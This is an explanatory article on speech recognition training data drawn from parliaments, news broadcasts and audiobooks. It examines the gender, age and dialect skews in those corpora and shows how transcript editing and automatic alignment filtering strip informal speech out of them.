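# Speech recognition trained on parliamentary, broadcast and audiobook recordings: who and what the data leave out, and how accuracy suffers in conversation

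## Why recognisers are trained on parliaments, news and audiobooks

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, or recognisers, convert recorded speech into text. People use them to caption videos, dictate letters, give commands to phones and transcribe meetings. A recogniser learns from a speech corpus, which is a collection of recordings paired with the words spoken in them. Companies hold large private corpora, but much of the public data comes from parliaments, news broadcasters and volunteers who read books aloud, because these recordings come with text that others may reuse. Nearly all the speakers are adults, and most speak carefully.

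### How a recogniser learns

Software first cuts the audio into short frames, typically one every hundredth of a second, and turns each frame into a list of numbers describing the sound's energy at different frequencies. The training set pairs each utterance X with its transcript C. The aim is to estimate P(C|X), the probability of every possible transcript given the sound (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, 2023).

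In one common design, the network produces text one letter or word-piece at a time, assigning a probability to every candidate given the audio and the text so far. The training program adds up −log p(correct candidate) over the whole transcript, adjusts the network's weights to make that sum smaller, then moves to the next pair of recording and transcript. The sum measures errors only on these pairs, so reducing it does not require the network to handle voices or phrasings that never occur in them.

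Older systems had three separate parts. An acoustic model mapped frames of audio to speech sounds, a pronunciation lexicon mapped sounds to words, and a language model estimated which word sequences were likely. Developers trained the parts separately and compiled the lexicon by hand, which *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) lists among the drawbacks of the approach. The language model needed only text, so developers could train it on material unrelated to the speech recordings. For a Norwegian recogniser, Solberg and Ortiz (2022), in *The Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus*, used a language model built from about 13 million sentences of newspaper text.

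End-to-end recognisers replace the separate parts with one network that developers train as a whole. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, describe these recognisers as now dominant. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that the common encoder-decoder type of network also learns a language model implicitly from its training transcripts. A network trained on parliamentary debates therefore learns parliamentary phrasing as well as parliamentary voices, though developers can still add an external language model afterwards.

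Transcribed speech is scarcer than untranscribed audio, so developers often train in two stages. They first pre-train a network to predict hidden stretches of untranscribed audio, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of transcribed speech. For *VoxPopuli*, Wang, Rivière and colleagues (2021) collected about 400,000 hours of European Parliament audio without transcripts and 1,800 hours with them. Recognisers trained only on the transcribed part had an average error rate of 37.5%, compared with 15.3% for those first pre-trained on 10,000 of the untranscribed hours. For Slovene, which had 10 transcribed hours, the rate was 96.5% without pre-training and 26.1% with it. The two sets of recognisers also differed in network design, so pre-training may not account for all of the improvement.

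Pre-training can also use transcribed audio. OpenAI trained its Whisper recogniser on 680,000 hours of it, and other researchers now routinely fine-tune the model for a particular language.

### Counting the errors

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a reference transcript, using as few edits as possible, and computes

WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference.

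If someone says "we will vote on the bill today" and the recogniser prints "we vote on the bills later today", it has deleted "will", substituted "bills" for "bill" and inserted "later". Three errors against seven spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 42.9%.

The character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way, but with characters instead of words. The slip from "bill" to "bills" counts as one error in seven words under WER, but only one in thirty characters, including spaces, under CER. Researchers often prefer CER for Chinese, and corpus builders use it to check whether a section of transcript matches a section of audio.

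Jurafsky and Martin give a real example of recognition errors in casual speech. A caller in a telephone corpus says "um the phone is", breaks off, and starts again with "i left". Such hesitations, repetitions and false starts are called disfluencies. The recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion in 13 words, a word error rate (WER) of 76.9%. Scoring programs often standardise or remove "um" and "uh" before counting errors, so two WERs for the same recording may not be comparable.

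WER can exceed 100% because it counts words the recogniser wrongly inserts. *WorldSpeech* (Asonitis, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a WER of 472% for a version of Whisper on Samoan, so the output contained several wrong words for every word spoken. Fine-tuning on Samoan parliamentary speech reduced the WER to 39%.

Researchers report a change in WER either in percentage points or relative to the starting value, and the two measures can rank results differently. By fine-tuning on parliamentary speech, Solberg and Ortiz cut the WER on a separate Norwegian test from 48.4% to 37.3%, a drop of 11.1 points, or 22.9% of the original rate. Pfisterer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *EuroSpeech*, cut Estonian from 18.4% to 9.9%, a smaller drop in points (8.5) but a larger relative one (46%). The headline figure in *EuroSpeech*, a 41.8% reduction, is the mean of six languages' relative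 drops, whereas the mean WER itself fell by 48%, from 29.2% to 15.1%. The starting value also matters when comparing groups of speakers. If two groups' rates are five points apart, the higher is double the lower at 5% and 10%, but only about a ninth higher at 45% and 50%.

### What makes these recordings attractive

Parliaments are the richest of the three sources. They often have to publish transcripts, and their recordings are frequently in the public domain. Public-domain status also resolves many privacy questions about storing people's voices, as Ljubešić, Rupnik and Koržinek note in *The ParlaSpeech Collection of Automatically Generated Speech and Text Datasets* (2024). The speakers are public figures, so their names and biographical details are on record. Parliaments also sit for hours at a time and keep producing new recordings. *VoxKnesset* (2026), for example, draws about 8,825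 hours from sixteen years of plenary sessions of the Israeli parliament.

Many languages have little other transcribed speech to train on. Ljubešić and colleagues report that Croatian, an official EU language with four million speakers, had no open corpus of transcribed speech until they built one from parliamentary debates. *FT Speech* (2020) describes its nine years of Danish parliamentary recordings as moving Danish from a medium-resource to a high-resource language in open speech data. Pfisterer and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that acceptable recognition needs at least 1,000 hours of transcribed speech per language, and most national parliaments have more than that in their archives.

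Cost is the main reason recognisers are trained on parliaments, news and audiobooks. For Solberg and Ortiz's Norwegian corpus, trained linguists and philologists corrected a machine draft of every sentence and a second transcriber checked the result, which produced 140 hours. Pfisterer and colleagues used software to match existing official transcripts to the audio and obtained 3,867 hours of Norwegian. Matching for all 22 countries in their project took about 5,500 hours of graphics-processor time. The cheaper hours are not equivalent, since the official text is not always what the speaker said, but their much larger volume makes them attractive.

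Audiobooks are read from text that already exists. Volunteers for the LibriVox project record copyright-free books and release the audio freely, and *CSS10* (2019) gives the accompanying text as a main reason for using these recordings. LibriSpeech, a corpus of roughly 1,000 hours from this source, became a standard test for English, and *LibriTTS* (2019) attributes LibriSpeech's popularity partly to its unrestrictive licence. However, copyright-free books are mostly old, and *SPGISpeech* (2021) notes that audiobook corpora lean towards older works and away from modern registers of English, and lack many of the acoustic features of spontaneous speech.

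Broadcast news suits training well because a station's web page may carry the audio and the article side by side. But it is harder to share than parliamentary recordings or audiobooks, since broadcasters usually own their programmes. Solberg and Ortiz cite copyright and privacy as obstacles to redistributing such audio. Asonitis and colleagues rely largely on broadcasters funded by the United States government. They treat Voice of America's output as free of copyright, but for Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty they release only transcripts, links and timestamps, so users must fetch the audio themselves.

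### How much there is

EuroSpeech and WorldSpeech, both from ETH Zurich, are among the largest public speech corpora with human-written transcripts. Both are meant to provide transcribed speech in languages that have little of it.

| Corpus | Recordings | Languages | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldSpeech, Asonitis and colleagues | Mostly parliaments, with broadcasters and audiobooks | 76 | 64,970 |
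| EuroSpeech, Pfisterer and colleagues | 22 European national parliaments | 22 | 61,006 |
| *Libriheavy* | LibriVox audiobooks | 1 (English) | 50,794 |
| *VoxKnesset* | Israeli parliament | 1 (Hebrew) | about 8,825 |
| VoxPopuli, transcribed part, Wang and colleagues | European Parliament | 16 | 1,791 |

The audiobook row comes from *Libriheavy* (2023), which pairs most of a 60,000-hour LibriVox collection with the text of the books. For EuroSpeech, Pfisterer and colleagues matched about 78,000 hours of audio to text. The figure of 61,006 hours includes only audio whose official and machine transcripts differ by a character error rate (CER) of under 30%. The main version of the corpus sets the limit at 20% and has 50,573 hours.

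Asonitis and colleagues list larger public collections, including one of 950,000 hours and another of about 370,000 hours from YouTube, but recognisers wrote the transcripts for both, and these contain errors. The largest collections of spontaneous speech, including Whisper's training data, are not public. For 48 of the 76 languages in WorldSpeech, its makers know of no larger public corpus with human transcripts. The largest earlier one they found for Burmese had 18 hours, while WorldSpeech has 865. They found none for Kreol Seselwa, the creole of Seychelles. WorldSpeech has about 1,600 hours of it, all from the National Assembly, so anyone building a recogniser for the language from public data will train it largely on politicians' speech.

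### Four ways of speaking

Formality is a matter of degree, but research on recognisers needs at least four categories.

- **Read speech** is speech read aloud from a text, as in the LibriSpeech audiobooks.
- **Prepared speech** is planned beforehand and delivered formally. A minister's opening statement in a parliamentary debate is an example.
- **Spontaneous speech** is composed while speaking. In one part of NB Tale, a Norwegian corpus, 365 people each talk for two minutes on a subject of their choice.
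- **Conversational speech** is spontaneous speech between people who take turns, interrupt and overlap. The CALLHOME corpus has 120 unscripted half-hour telephone calls, mostly between relatives or close friends.

The NB Tale recordings test recognisers on spontaneous speech, but without the overlaps and interruptions of a family phone call. Jurafsky and Martin rank conversation between people as the hardest speech to recognise and read speech as relatively easy. They suggest that people speak more slowly and clearly when they read without an audience or talk to a machine.

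Parliamentary recordings contain both scripted and unscripted speech, since members read from manuscripts but also answer questions and improvise. Solberg and Ortiz asked the Norwegian parliament's stenographers to help them find meetings with a lot of unplanned speech. They describe the resulting corpus as the first public Norwegian corpus of unscripted speech designed for training recognisers. How formal a parliamentary corpus is therefore depends on which sittings its makers choose and which speech remains after the audio is matched to text.

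### The makers' own warning

Asonitis and colleagues say that the speakers in WorldSpeech are skewed towards people who are "adult, formally educated and from public-facing professions", and do not represent the languages' speakers as a whole. They say the style is closer to formal prepared speech than to conversation, and that recognisers trained on WorldSpeech alone "may underperform on conversational input". Pfisterer and colleagues raise much the same concern about EuroSpeech, whose debates they call formal, planned and often repetitive, and extend it to regional accents and dialects.

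Neither paper measures the harm it warns about. Both teams tested their fine-tuned recognisers on read sentences or, for some languages in WorldSpeech, on held-out portions of the corpus, and neither team tested them on conversation. Nor did they break down errors by age, gender or schooling. WorldSpeech's published metadata give the language, source and session date of each clip but not the speaker's age or gender, so the description of the speakers rests on general knowledge of parliaments and newsrooms. That description is very plausible, but the two papers are not independent sources for it, since they share two authors.

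Neither team trained a recogniser from scratch on its corpus alone. Both started from Whisper, which had already been trained on an enormous, undisclosed mix of audio. Their tests don't show how fine-tuning such a recogniser on formal speech affects its handling of conversation.

The WorldSpeech warning also combines two problems. Demographic skew is a mismatch between the people in a corpus and the people a recogniser will serve, and it affects a child reading a story aloud. Stylistic skew is a mismatch between how people speak in the corpus and how they will speak in use, and it affects a member of parliament arguing over dinner. Recruiting more women or teenagers to read prepared sentences would reduce demographic skew but do little about stylistic skew. Recording conversations would help with speaking style, but would do little to broaden the range of speakers if they were all members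 of parliament.

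## Who is recorded: gender, age and background in the corpora

Researchers check a corpus for demographic skew by counting speakers, hours of speech or sentences. These measures can give different results because a corpus can include many women who each say little. Most counts cover gender, fewer cover age, and very few cover education, class or first language.

### Parliaments

Women make up 22% to 41% of speakers in the national parliament corpora with published speaker counts. Finland has the most detailed figures. In *Finnish Parliament ASR corpus*, Virkkunen, Rouhe and colleagues (2022) combined 3,087 hours of plenary speech from 2008 to 2020 with the parliament's own data on 449 speakers. Women made up 40% of the speakers and produced 40% of the audio. Women and men under 53 contributed about equally, but men dominated among older speakers.

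Of the 434 speakers in the Danish corpus *FT Speech*, 176 (41%) are women. The development and test sets have equal numbers of women and men, so the imbalance is all in the training set, where 146 of 374 speakers (39%) are women. For Norway, Solberg and Ortiz give women's share as 38.3% but do not say whether this is a share of speakers or of speech.

The share of women is lower in the four parliaments covered by *ParlaSpeech 3.0* (Ljubešić, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025), whose 6,233 hours come from 725 women and 1,787 men. Women are 22% of the Czech speakers, 27% of the Polish, 29% of the Croatian and 37% of the Serbian. Men's share of the words is slightly larger than their share of the speakers. *MoRoVoc* (Avram, Bănescu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar balance for 93 hours of debates from Romania and Moldova, with 67.9% men and 32.1% women.

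The available gender count for the European Parliament, the source of the VoxPopuli recordings, comes from *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (2019). The paper adds speaker information to Europarl, a text collection of the parliament's debates. Men produced 67.39% of the sentences in the English–French part, and the other language pairs differed little because they contain much of the same material. This is only indirect evidence about VoxPopuli, since it counts sentences of text rather than hours of audio.

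Women's share of seats in a parliament is a poor guide to their share of the recorded speech. *A Greek Parliament Proceedings Dataset for Computational Linguistics and Political Analysis* (Dritsa, Thoma and colleagues, 2022) draws on 1.28 million speeches from 1989 to 2020 to compare women's share of seats with their share of the transcribed text in six major parties, term by term. Women's share of speech exceeded their share of seats in most terms in only two parties, both on the left. Women's share of seats in the whole parliament rose over the three decades, but women never held half the seats in any of the six parties.

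A corpus can also become outdated as the parliament changes. Women held 94 of Finland's 200 seats (47%) in 2022, but their share of the corpus, whose recordings end in 2020, is still 40%.

### Broadcast news

In French news recordings, women's share of the data depends on whether one counts speakers or speaking time. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019), in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, examined just under 100 hours of training data from four corpora that most academic researchers on French speech recognition used. The corpora contained radio and television programmes aired between 1998 and 2013. Women were 33% of the 2,506 speakers but had only 23% of the speaking time. On average, each woman spoke for about 1.6 minutes and each man for about 2.8.

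Part of the difference comes from the people who speak most. Garnerin and colleagues classed a speaker as an "Anchor" if they had more than 1% of both a programme's speaking turns and its speaking time. The 95 Anchors were under 4% of all speakers but supplied 36% of the audio. Of these, 28 were women, who averaged 15.9 minutes each, compared with 25.2 for the men. Women also spoke less than men among occasional speakers, making up 34% of the people but 25% of the speaking time.

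These recordings are old, and French news has changed since. Arcom's *La représentation des femmes dans les programmes audiovisuels qui concourent à l'information* (2026), a report by the French broadcasting regulator, covers more than 700 programmes on 25 television and radio channels in the 2024–25 season. Women were 39% of the nearly 17,000 people who appeared and had 37% of the speaking time. Their share of appearances was 34% when the series began in 2013 and has not changed since 2023.

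The 23% and 37% figures for women's share of speaking time are not directly comparable, because Arcom's sample includes documentaries and culture magazines and favours programmes with large audiences. In news bulletins, the closest match to the older corpora, women made up 39% of the people who appeared but had 44% of the speaking time. Arcom attributes the difference to women who speak off screen and so are not counted as present. In news magazines, women made up 38% of the people but had 30% of the speaking time. Women were 51% of presenters but only 34% of studio guests and 28% of experts, so a corpus built from today's bulletins would probably be much closer to balance than one built from interviews and discussion programmes.

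Worldwide, the change has been slower. The Global Media Monitoring Project's *GMMP 2025 Key Findings* (2025) is based on news from 6 May 2025, which volunteers and researchers coded in many countries. Women were 26% of the people seen, heard or spoken about in print and broadcast news, nine points more than in 1995, but only two of those points came in the second half of the period. The share was about 40% in North America and 19% in Asia and in the Middle East. This measure includes people whom newspapers only mention, so it is a poor guide to whose voices are recorded. The share of reporters who were women, a somewhat more useful figure, rose from 28% in 1995 to 41% in 2025.

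### Audiobooks, and where women are not a minority

LibriSpeech, the standard English audiobook corpus, has nearly equal numbers of women and men, with 1,201 women (48%) and 1,283 men. These counts are the difference between the totals with and without LibriSpeech in *Gender Representation in Open Source Speech Resources* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2020), which surveyed 66 corpora on OpenSLR, a site that offers speech data for free download. They add up to the 2,484 readers that *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025) reports for the corpus.

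LibriSpeech's makers balanced the number of readers and the amount of speech from each gender, so the corpus does not show who volunteers for LibriVox. It does show that selection can produce a balanced corpus when there are enough recordings to choose from. *Generating Multilingual Gender-Ambiguous Text-to-Speech Voices* (2022) uses 163 hours from LibriTTS, another corpus of LibriVox recordings, read by 421 women and 457 men. These figures do not show who volunteers either, because the researchers wanted a balanced set.

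Languages other than English have far fewer readers to choose from. *MLS* (2020), which describes a multilingual corpus made from LibriVox, lists 4,214 readers for about 71,500 hours of English. For Dutch it lists 91 readers and about 2,250 hours, or about 25 per reader. French has 114 readers, Portuguese 31 and Italian 28. With so few people, one or two prolific readers can give women or men more of the hours even if the numbers of each are equal.

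Across all the OpenSLR corpora with usable counts, Garnerin and colleagues found 3,050 women and 3,022 men. Most of these corpora contain elicited speech, which was produced specifically for the corpus. Women were 53% of the speakers in elicited corpora and 64% in corpora intended for speech synthesis, where developers often want female voices. In corpora of speech that would have existed anyway, such as talks and broadcasts, women were 47% of the speakers with LibriSpeech included and 32% without it. The 32% figure is weak evidence by itself because it comes from only four small corpora with 210 speakers, but it is consistent with the parliamentary and broadcast counts.

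Women are therefore a minority mainly in corpora built from existing recordings. Corpus makers who recruit speakers can avoid this imbalance even at a very large scale. *VAANI* (2026) describes a corpus of India's languages with 158,441 recruited speakers, 52.81% of them women.

| Recordings or text | Source of the figures | Years | Unit | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish parliament | Virkkunen and colleagues | 2008–2020 | Speakers; hours | 40%; 40% |
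| Danish parliament | *FT Speech* | 2010–2019 | Speakers | 41% |
| Norwegian parliament | Solberg and Ortiz | 2017–2018 | Not stated | 38.3% |
| Croatian, Czech, Polish and Serbian parliaments | Ljubešić and colleagues | 2013–2023 | Speakers | 29% |
| Romanian and Moldovan parliaments | Avram and colleagues | Published 2025 | Speakers | 32.1% |
| European Parliament, text only | *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* | Published 2019 | Sentences | 32.6% |
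| French news corpora | Garnerin and colleagues | 1998–2013 | Speakers; hours | 33%; 23% |
| French news and factual programmes | Arcom | 2024–2025 | People on air; speaking time | 39%; 37% |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | Garnerin and colleagues | Released 2015 | Speakers | 48% |

### Missing and uncertain labels

Of the 66 corpora in the 2020 survey, 24 (36.4%) gave no information about gender, and almost a fifth gave no information about speakers at all. Only five reported speaking time separately for women and men. This is a serious gap because the French data show that speaker counts alone can make a corpus look more balanced than it is. Garnerin and colleagues also counted utterances, but the totals meant little because corpora divide speech into utterances so differently.

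A 2020 study found that newer corpora were more likely to record speakers' gender. It is unclear whether that trend has continued. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, still cites the 2020 figures for how often this information is missing.

At least one recent case is worse than the 2020 average. Volunteers for the Common Voice project record short sentences and may choose whether to state their age and gender. According to *Pashto Common Voice* (2026), 98% of the speakers in the project's Pashto collection did not report their gender. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) reports that 42% of the clips in the same collection have no gender label. The two figures may describe different releases, but both could be true of the same release if the few volunteers who stated their gender recorded a large share of the clips.

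Most of the Pashto clips with a gender label are labelled female. *From Scarcity to Scale* reports a check of 300 randomly chosen unlabelled clips, in which many of the voices sounded male. The paper presents this as an illustration, not an estimate, but it is still a good reason not to treat the labelled part of a corpus as representative of the whole. Requiring volunteers to state their gender would produce better counts but give them less privacy.

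Even when every speaker is labelled, the speakers may not have supplied the labels themselves. Dritsa and colleagues inferred the gender of Greek politicians from their names. For MoRoVoc, annotators assigned both gender and age, with an average accuracy of 91%. For seven of the OpenSLR corpora, Garnerin and colleagues added missing gender labels by hand, sometimes by listening to people speak languages the researchers did not know. They acknowledge that this relies on stereotypes of how men and women sound. None of the 66 corpora mentioned non-binary speakers.

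### Children and older people

Parliamentary corpora lack children because children cannot stand for election, so neither adding more sittings nor selecting recordings carefully will help. Young adults are nearly absent. In the Europarl text, people aged 20 to 30 produced 0.71% of the sentences, while those aged 50 to 60 produced 43.76%. Avram and colleagues report that 76.4% of their speakers were between 40 and 60, and only 0.6% were under 30 or over 70. The median age in ParlaSpeech 3.0 is 50.

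News programmes include some young people, and Arcom has a category for those who appear to be under 20. LibriSpeech, an audiobook corpus, records its readers' gender but not their age, so its metadata cannot show whether any are teenagers. Younger children are very unlikely to be among them, because the volunteers have to read long passages of adult prose fluently.

Because children are absent from the corpora, a recogniser trained on them has no examples of how children's voices sound, in addition to the gap in vocabulary. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* explains that children have shorter vocal tracts than adults, which changes the pitch of their voices and their formants, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another.

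Women are underrepresented among older speakers. Men dominate the Finnish recordings among speakers over 53. In Europarl, men produce more of the sentences than women in every age group except the small one aged 20 to 30. The pattern is the same in French broadcasting, where Arcom reports that women are 49% of the people on air who appear to be 20 to 34 but 34% of those who appear to be over 50. Among presenters and journalists, women's share falls from 53% of those who appear to be under 35 to 28% of those who appear to be over 50. Separate totals for gender and age would hide this, because a corpus could have acceptable shares of women and of older people but very few older women.

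Corpora of recruited speakers can also have gaps in age. In the VAANI corpus, 61% of the speakers are between 20 and 30, and 0.15% are over 70. Fair-Speech, a corpus of spoken commands for smart speakers, has 593 paid participants who reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, first language and socio-economic background. This makes it useful for comparing groups, but *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that it lacks children and old adults, the two age groups for which there is the strongest phonetic reason to expect different error rates. Parliaments over-represent the middle-aged and these recruited corpora mostly attract younger adults, so combining them would still leave few speakers at either end of the age range.

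### Education, class, dialect and first language

*WorldSpeech* describes its speakers as formally educated, but few other corpora contain the data to check whether their speakers are equally so. The Finnish parliament does publish its members' education, so Virkkunen and colleagues could separate speakers in the Finnish corpus with at least a master's degree from the rest. VAANI also records education, along with self-reported socio-economic status. About 38% of its speakers finished twelfth grade, 34% are graduates and 15% stopped after tenth grade. That is a wider range than one would expect in a parliament, though *VAANI* acknowledges thinner coverage of less educated and poorer people.

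The occupations that Arcom's coders attributed to people on air give some evidence on class in broadcasting. Women were 34% of those coded as managers and professionals, compared with about 43% in the French workforce. The gap was far larger among clerical and service employees, where women were 33% on air and 75% in the workforce. Among manual workers, women's share was higher on air (28%) than in the workforce (20%). Women in ordinary office, shop and care jobs are therefore especially scarce in these programmes, which the overall figure of 39% does not show. People with a visible disability were 0.7% of those on air.

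The amount of dialect in parliamentary speech varies between countries. Norwegian has no spoken standard, and members of the Norwegian parliament usually speak in their own dialects. Solberg and Ortiz had a linguist listen to each member's longest sentence and, where possible, assign the speaker to one of five regions. They also recorded birthplaces, which allow finer distinctions. Danish members also come from across the country, but *FT Speech* reports that their speech in the chamber converges on Standard Danish. Members' constituencies would therefore be a reasonable guide to the accents in the Norwegian recordings but would be misleading for the Danish ones.

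Selection can narrow the range further. MoRoVoc has roughly equal amounts of speech from Romania and Moldova, and its makers labelled every clip as one variety or the other. They removed clips with ambiguous accents, which suited their purpose of training software to tell the two varieties apart but left the corpus with fewer mixed-accent speakers than the debates had. The two labels also do not cover the five regional varieties that linguists traditionally distinguish in Romania.

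The corpora give the least information about non-native speakers. Since national parliaments generally admit only citizens, recent immigrants are unlikely to appear in their recordings. *FT Speech* notes that some members may come from Greenland or the Faroe Islands and have a first language other than Danish, but it gives no number. Purpose-built corpora can represent non-native speakers better. In NB Tale, 136 of the 365 people who speak spontaneously are not native speakers of Norwegian.

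### From presence to error

Auditing who is recorded in a corpus is not enough to predict whose speech will be recognised less accurately. Women are a minority in both the French and the Finnish data, yet a recogniser trained on the French recordings made more errors on women's speech than on men's, while one trained on the Finnish recordings made fewer.

Percentages also don't show how much speech is available for training. Women's speech makes up 40% of the Finnish corpus, or about 1,235 hours, and 23% of the French one, or 22.5 hours. If a recogniser needs a certain amount of women's speech, the Finnish corpus may have plenty despite its imbalance, but if the ratio of women to men matters more, extra hours with the same ratio would not help. Researchers can't settle this by counting speakers; they have to train recognisers on different mixtures and compare the errors.

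## How editing and automatic matching remove informal speech

Most counts of speakers describe a finished corpus, after its makers have discarded a large part of the recordings. A parliament's official record is edited, so software compares it with the recordings and keeps only the stretches where the two agree closely. Improvised replies need more editing than prepared speeches, so they are more likely to be discarded, which can make the corpus more formal than the debates it came from.

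### From a day's sitting to short segments

Finnish plenary recordings last from 15 minutes to 18 hours, but speech recognisers are usually trained on clips of under 30 seconds. Pfisterer and colleagues devised a procedure for cutting such recordings into clips and matching them to transcripts when they built EuroSpeech, and Asonitis and colleagues adapted it for WorldSpeech.

1. Software detects where people are speaking and cuts the recording at the silences. EuroSpeech's segments last 3 to 20 seconds and WorldSpeech's 3 to 30.
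2. An existing recogniser, often a version of Whisper, writes a rough transcript of each segment.
3. A program slides a window of the same length as the rough transcript through the official record, starting where the previous match ended. At each position it computes the character error rate (CER) between the two texts. It takes the first position with a CER below 30% or, if there is none, the best three.
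4. The program adjusts each candidate, moving its start by up to 15 words in either direction and making it up to 15 words longer or shorter. That allows up to 31 × 31 = 961 combinations, from which it picks the one with the lowest CER.
5. If the match is still poor, the program searches again from the beginning of the record. If that fails too, EuroSpeech's version stores the best match it can find nearby, however bad.
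6. A filter keeps the segment only if its CER is below a limit, which is 30% in WorldSpeech and 20% in the main version of EuroSpeech. The matching words of the official record become the segment's transcript.

In this procedure, the CER measures how much the recogniser's rough transcript differs from an edited record, and either can be wrong. A CER of 25% may mean that a transcriber rewrote a quarter of the sentence, that the recogniser misheard a quarter of it, or some mixture of the two, and the filter treats all three cases the same way.

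Other teams set the limit differently. For the ParlaSpeech corpora, Ljubešić and colleagues filtered sentence by sentence, discarding any with a CER above 10%. *Europarl-ST* (2019), which describes a corpus of European Parliament debates, applied limits of 15% to 20% to whole speeches, so a few badly matched passages could exclude an entire speech. Together with an earlier selection step, this filtering removed 60% to 80% of the original data.

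Some interaction disappears before the program compares any text. Ljubešić and colleagues removed very quiet speech, mainly to exclude untranscribed background conversations. For the Finnish corpus, Virkkunen and colleagues deleted other members' exclamations from the official text, and later dropped every segment with more than one speaker. Heckles and quick exchanges, the most conversational speech in a parliament, are therefore unlikely to reach the training set.

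### What transcribers change

Parliaments publish their records for people to read. Finnish parliamentary transcribers leave out hesitations, repetitions and colloquial pronunciations, correct slips of the tongue, and replace spoken grammar with its written equivalent. In an example that Virkkunen and colleagues take from Voutilainen (2017), a member says "me mennään", the everyday way of saying "we go", and the record has "me menemme", the standard written form.

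Suppose the first recogniser hears this phrase perfectly. Both versions have ten characters, counting the space. The first six are the same and the last four all differ, so

CER = 100 × 4 / 10 = 40%.

A segment consisting of only these two words would fail even WorldSpeech's 30% limit, although the recogniser made no mistake.

The same edit raises the CER much less in a longer segment. At the average pace of the Croatian parliamentary corpus, 100 characters take about seven seconds to say, and one such edit adds four points to the CER. If the recogniser makes no errors, a segment of that length can contain seven such edits and still pass a 30% limit, four at 20%, and two at 10%. A three-second segment has only about 40 characters, so two edits are enough to exclude it from the main version of EuroSpeech. The filter is therefore most likely to remove short remarks and speech that is colloquial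 throughout. A long formal sentence with an occasional colloquial form passes, but its transcript has the wrong words where that form was spoken.

Subtitles can depart even further from speech. *Refining Transcripts With TV Subtitles by Prompt-Based Weakly Supervised Training of ASR* (2025) compares the subtitles of Flemish news, talk shows, entertainment and drama with word-for-word transcripts of the same audio, and reports a word error rate (WER) of 34.3%. People wrote the transcripts, so speech recognition errors cannot explain the difference.

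Recordings of people reading a known text have much less of this problem. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) applied a 10% limit to such recordings and lost only about 1.7% of the samples, whereas the same limit removes 59% of the matched hours in EuroSpeech. The comparison is rough because the recognisers used to check the read speech had been trained on other parts of the same recordings, and a further quality check excluded 3,837 whole recordings. Still, people reading aloud mostly say what is on the page. Audiobooks therefore lack informal speech from the start, while parliamentary corpora lose some of theirs through editing and matching.

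### How much goes

Pfisterer and colleagues matched 78,129 hours of audio to text. Of these, 78% pass a 30% limit and 65% pass a 20% limit, but only 41% (32,256 hours) pass a 10% limit. Keeping only text that closely follows the speech therefore means discarding more than half of the audio.

The missing hours include more than informal speech. The starting total includes the forced matches from step 5, some of which probably come from speech that the official record never covered. From 2,448 hours of Finnish plenary recordings made between 2015 and 2020, Virkkunen and colleagues kept 1,783 hours (73%). They lost 22% to muted microphones, untranscribed speech, and speech that the recogniser transcribed too poorly to match. The other 5% contained more than one speaker or was in Swedish. The researchers do not give separate amounts for each cause, so the share lost to informality is unknown.

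In Ljubešić and colleagues' Croatian data, 74% of the recogniser's output had a match in the parliamentary record that passed every filter. After checking the rest by hand, they concluded that the most common reason for a loss was speech that the parliament had not transcribed. Differences between the record and the spoken words came second, ahead of recogniser errors and matching mistakes. This ranking is based on the team's experience with one parliament, and they give no counts.

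The rule for choosing which matched speech to keep can matter as much as the quality of the match. Stankov, Kopp and Bojar (2025), in *ParCzech4Speech*, matched Czech parliamentary recordings to official text that leaves out disfluencies, repetitions and self-corrections. Of 6,431 hours of audio, 3,308 hours were matched words, but this overstates the loss because it excludes the pauses between words. They matched 91% of the words in the official text. They made two corpora from the matches. One contains only complete sentences in which every word was matched, and has 1,162 hours. The other accepts fragments, ending each one at the first unmatched word, and has 2,696 hours. If a member repeats a word and the record omits the repetition, the first corpus loses the entire sentence, while the second keeps the words on either side but still loses the repetition.

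Stankov and colleagues also excluded unusually slow or fast sentences, because an odd pace often means the timing is wrong or there is a long pause. On an earlier Czech corpus, this rule removed 31% of the sentences but only 15% of the hours. The excluded sentences averaged under three seconds. Many may well have had faulty timings, but the rule would also exclude hesitant answers and hurried asides.

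Ando and Fujihara (2021), in *Construction of a Large-scale Japanese ASR Corpus on TV Recordings*, matched subtitles to about 6,000 hours of Japanese television. They kept 53.2% of the subtitle words in variety shows, compared with 82.5% in documentaries and cultural programmes and 89.9% in news. As a result, the share of words from variety shows fell from 21% to 15%, and the share from news rose from 31% to 38%.

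Ando and Fujihara suggest background noise and spontaneity as reasons for the difference. Subtitles for variety shows also leave out spoken words that already appear on screen as images. The first recogniser was trained on academic speech, so it probably recognised newsreaders better than comedians. The study does not show how much each factor contributed, but together they shifted the corpus towards formal speech.

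### Edited text or a weak recogniser?

Segments fail the filter either because the official text differs from the speech or because the first recogniser made too many errors. A better recogniser can recover segments lost to recognition errors but should do little for those where the text differs. EuroSpeech's results for individual countries suggest that segments fail for both reasons. The last column in the table gives the WER of a standard version of Whisper on a separate test of read sentences, before any fine-tuning. Pfisterer and colleagues report it only for the six languages with the highest rates, so the others must be below 18.4%.

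| Parliament | Matched hours | Hours with CER below 20% | Share kept | Whisper's WER on read sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | 3,282 | 613 | 19% | 72.2% |
| Iceland | 1,586 | 647 | 41% | 20.0% |
| France | 5,477 | 2,250 | 41% | below 18.4% |
| Lithuania | 5,538 | 2,681 | 48% | 25.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5,212 | 2,609 | 50% | below 18.4% |
| Latvia | 2,047 | 1,219 | 60% | 19.3% |
| Slovenia | 1,338 | 1,156 | 86% | 20.5% |
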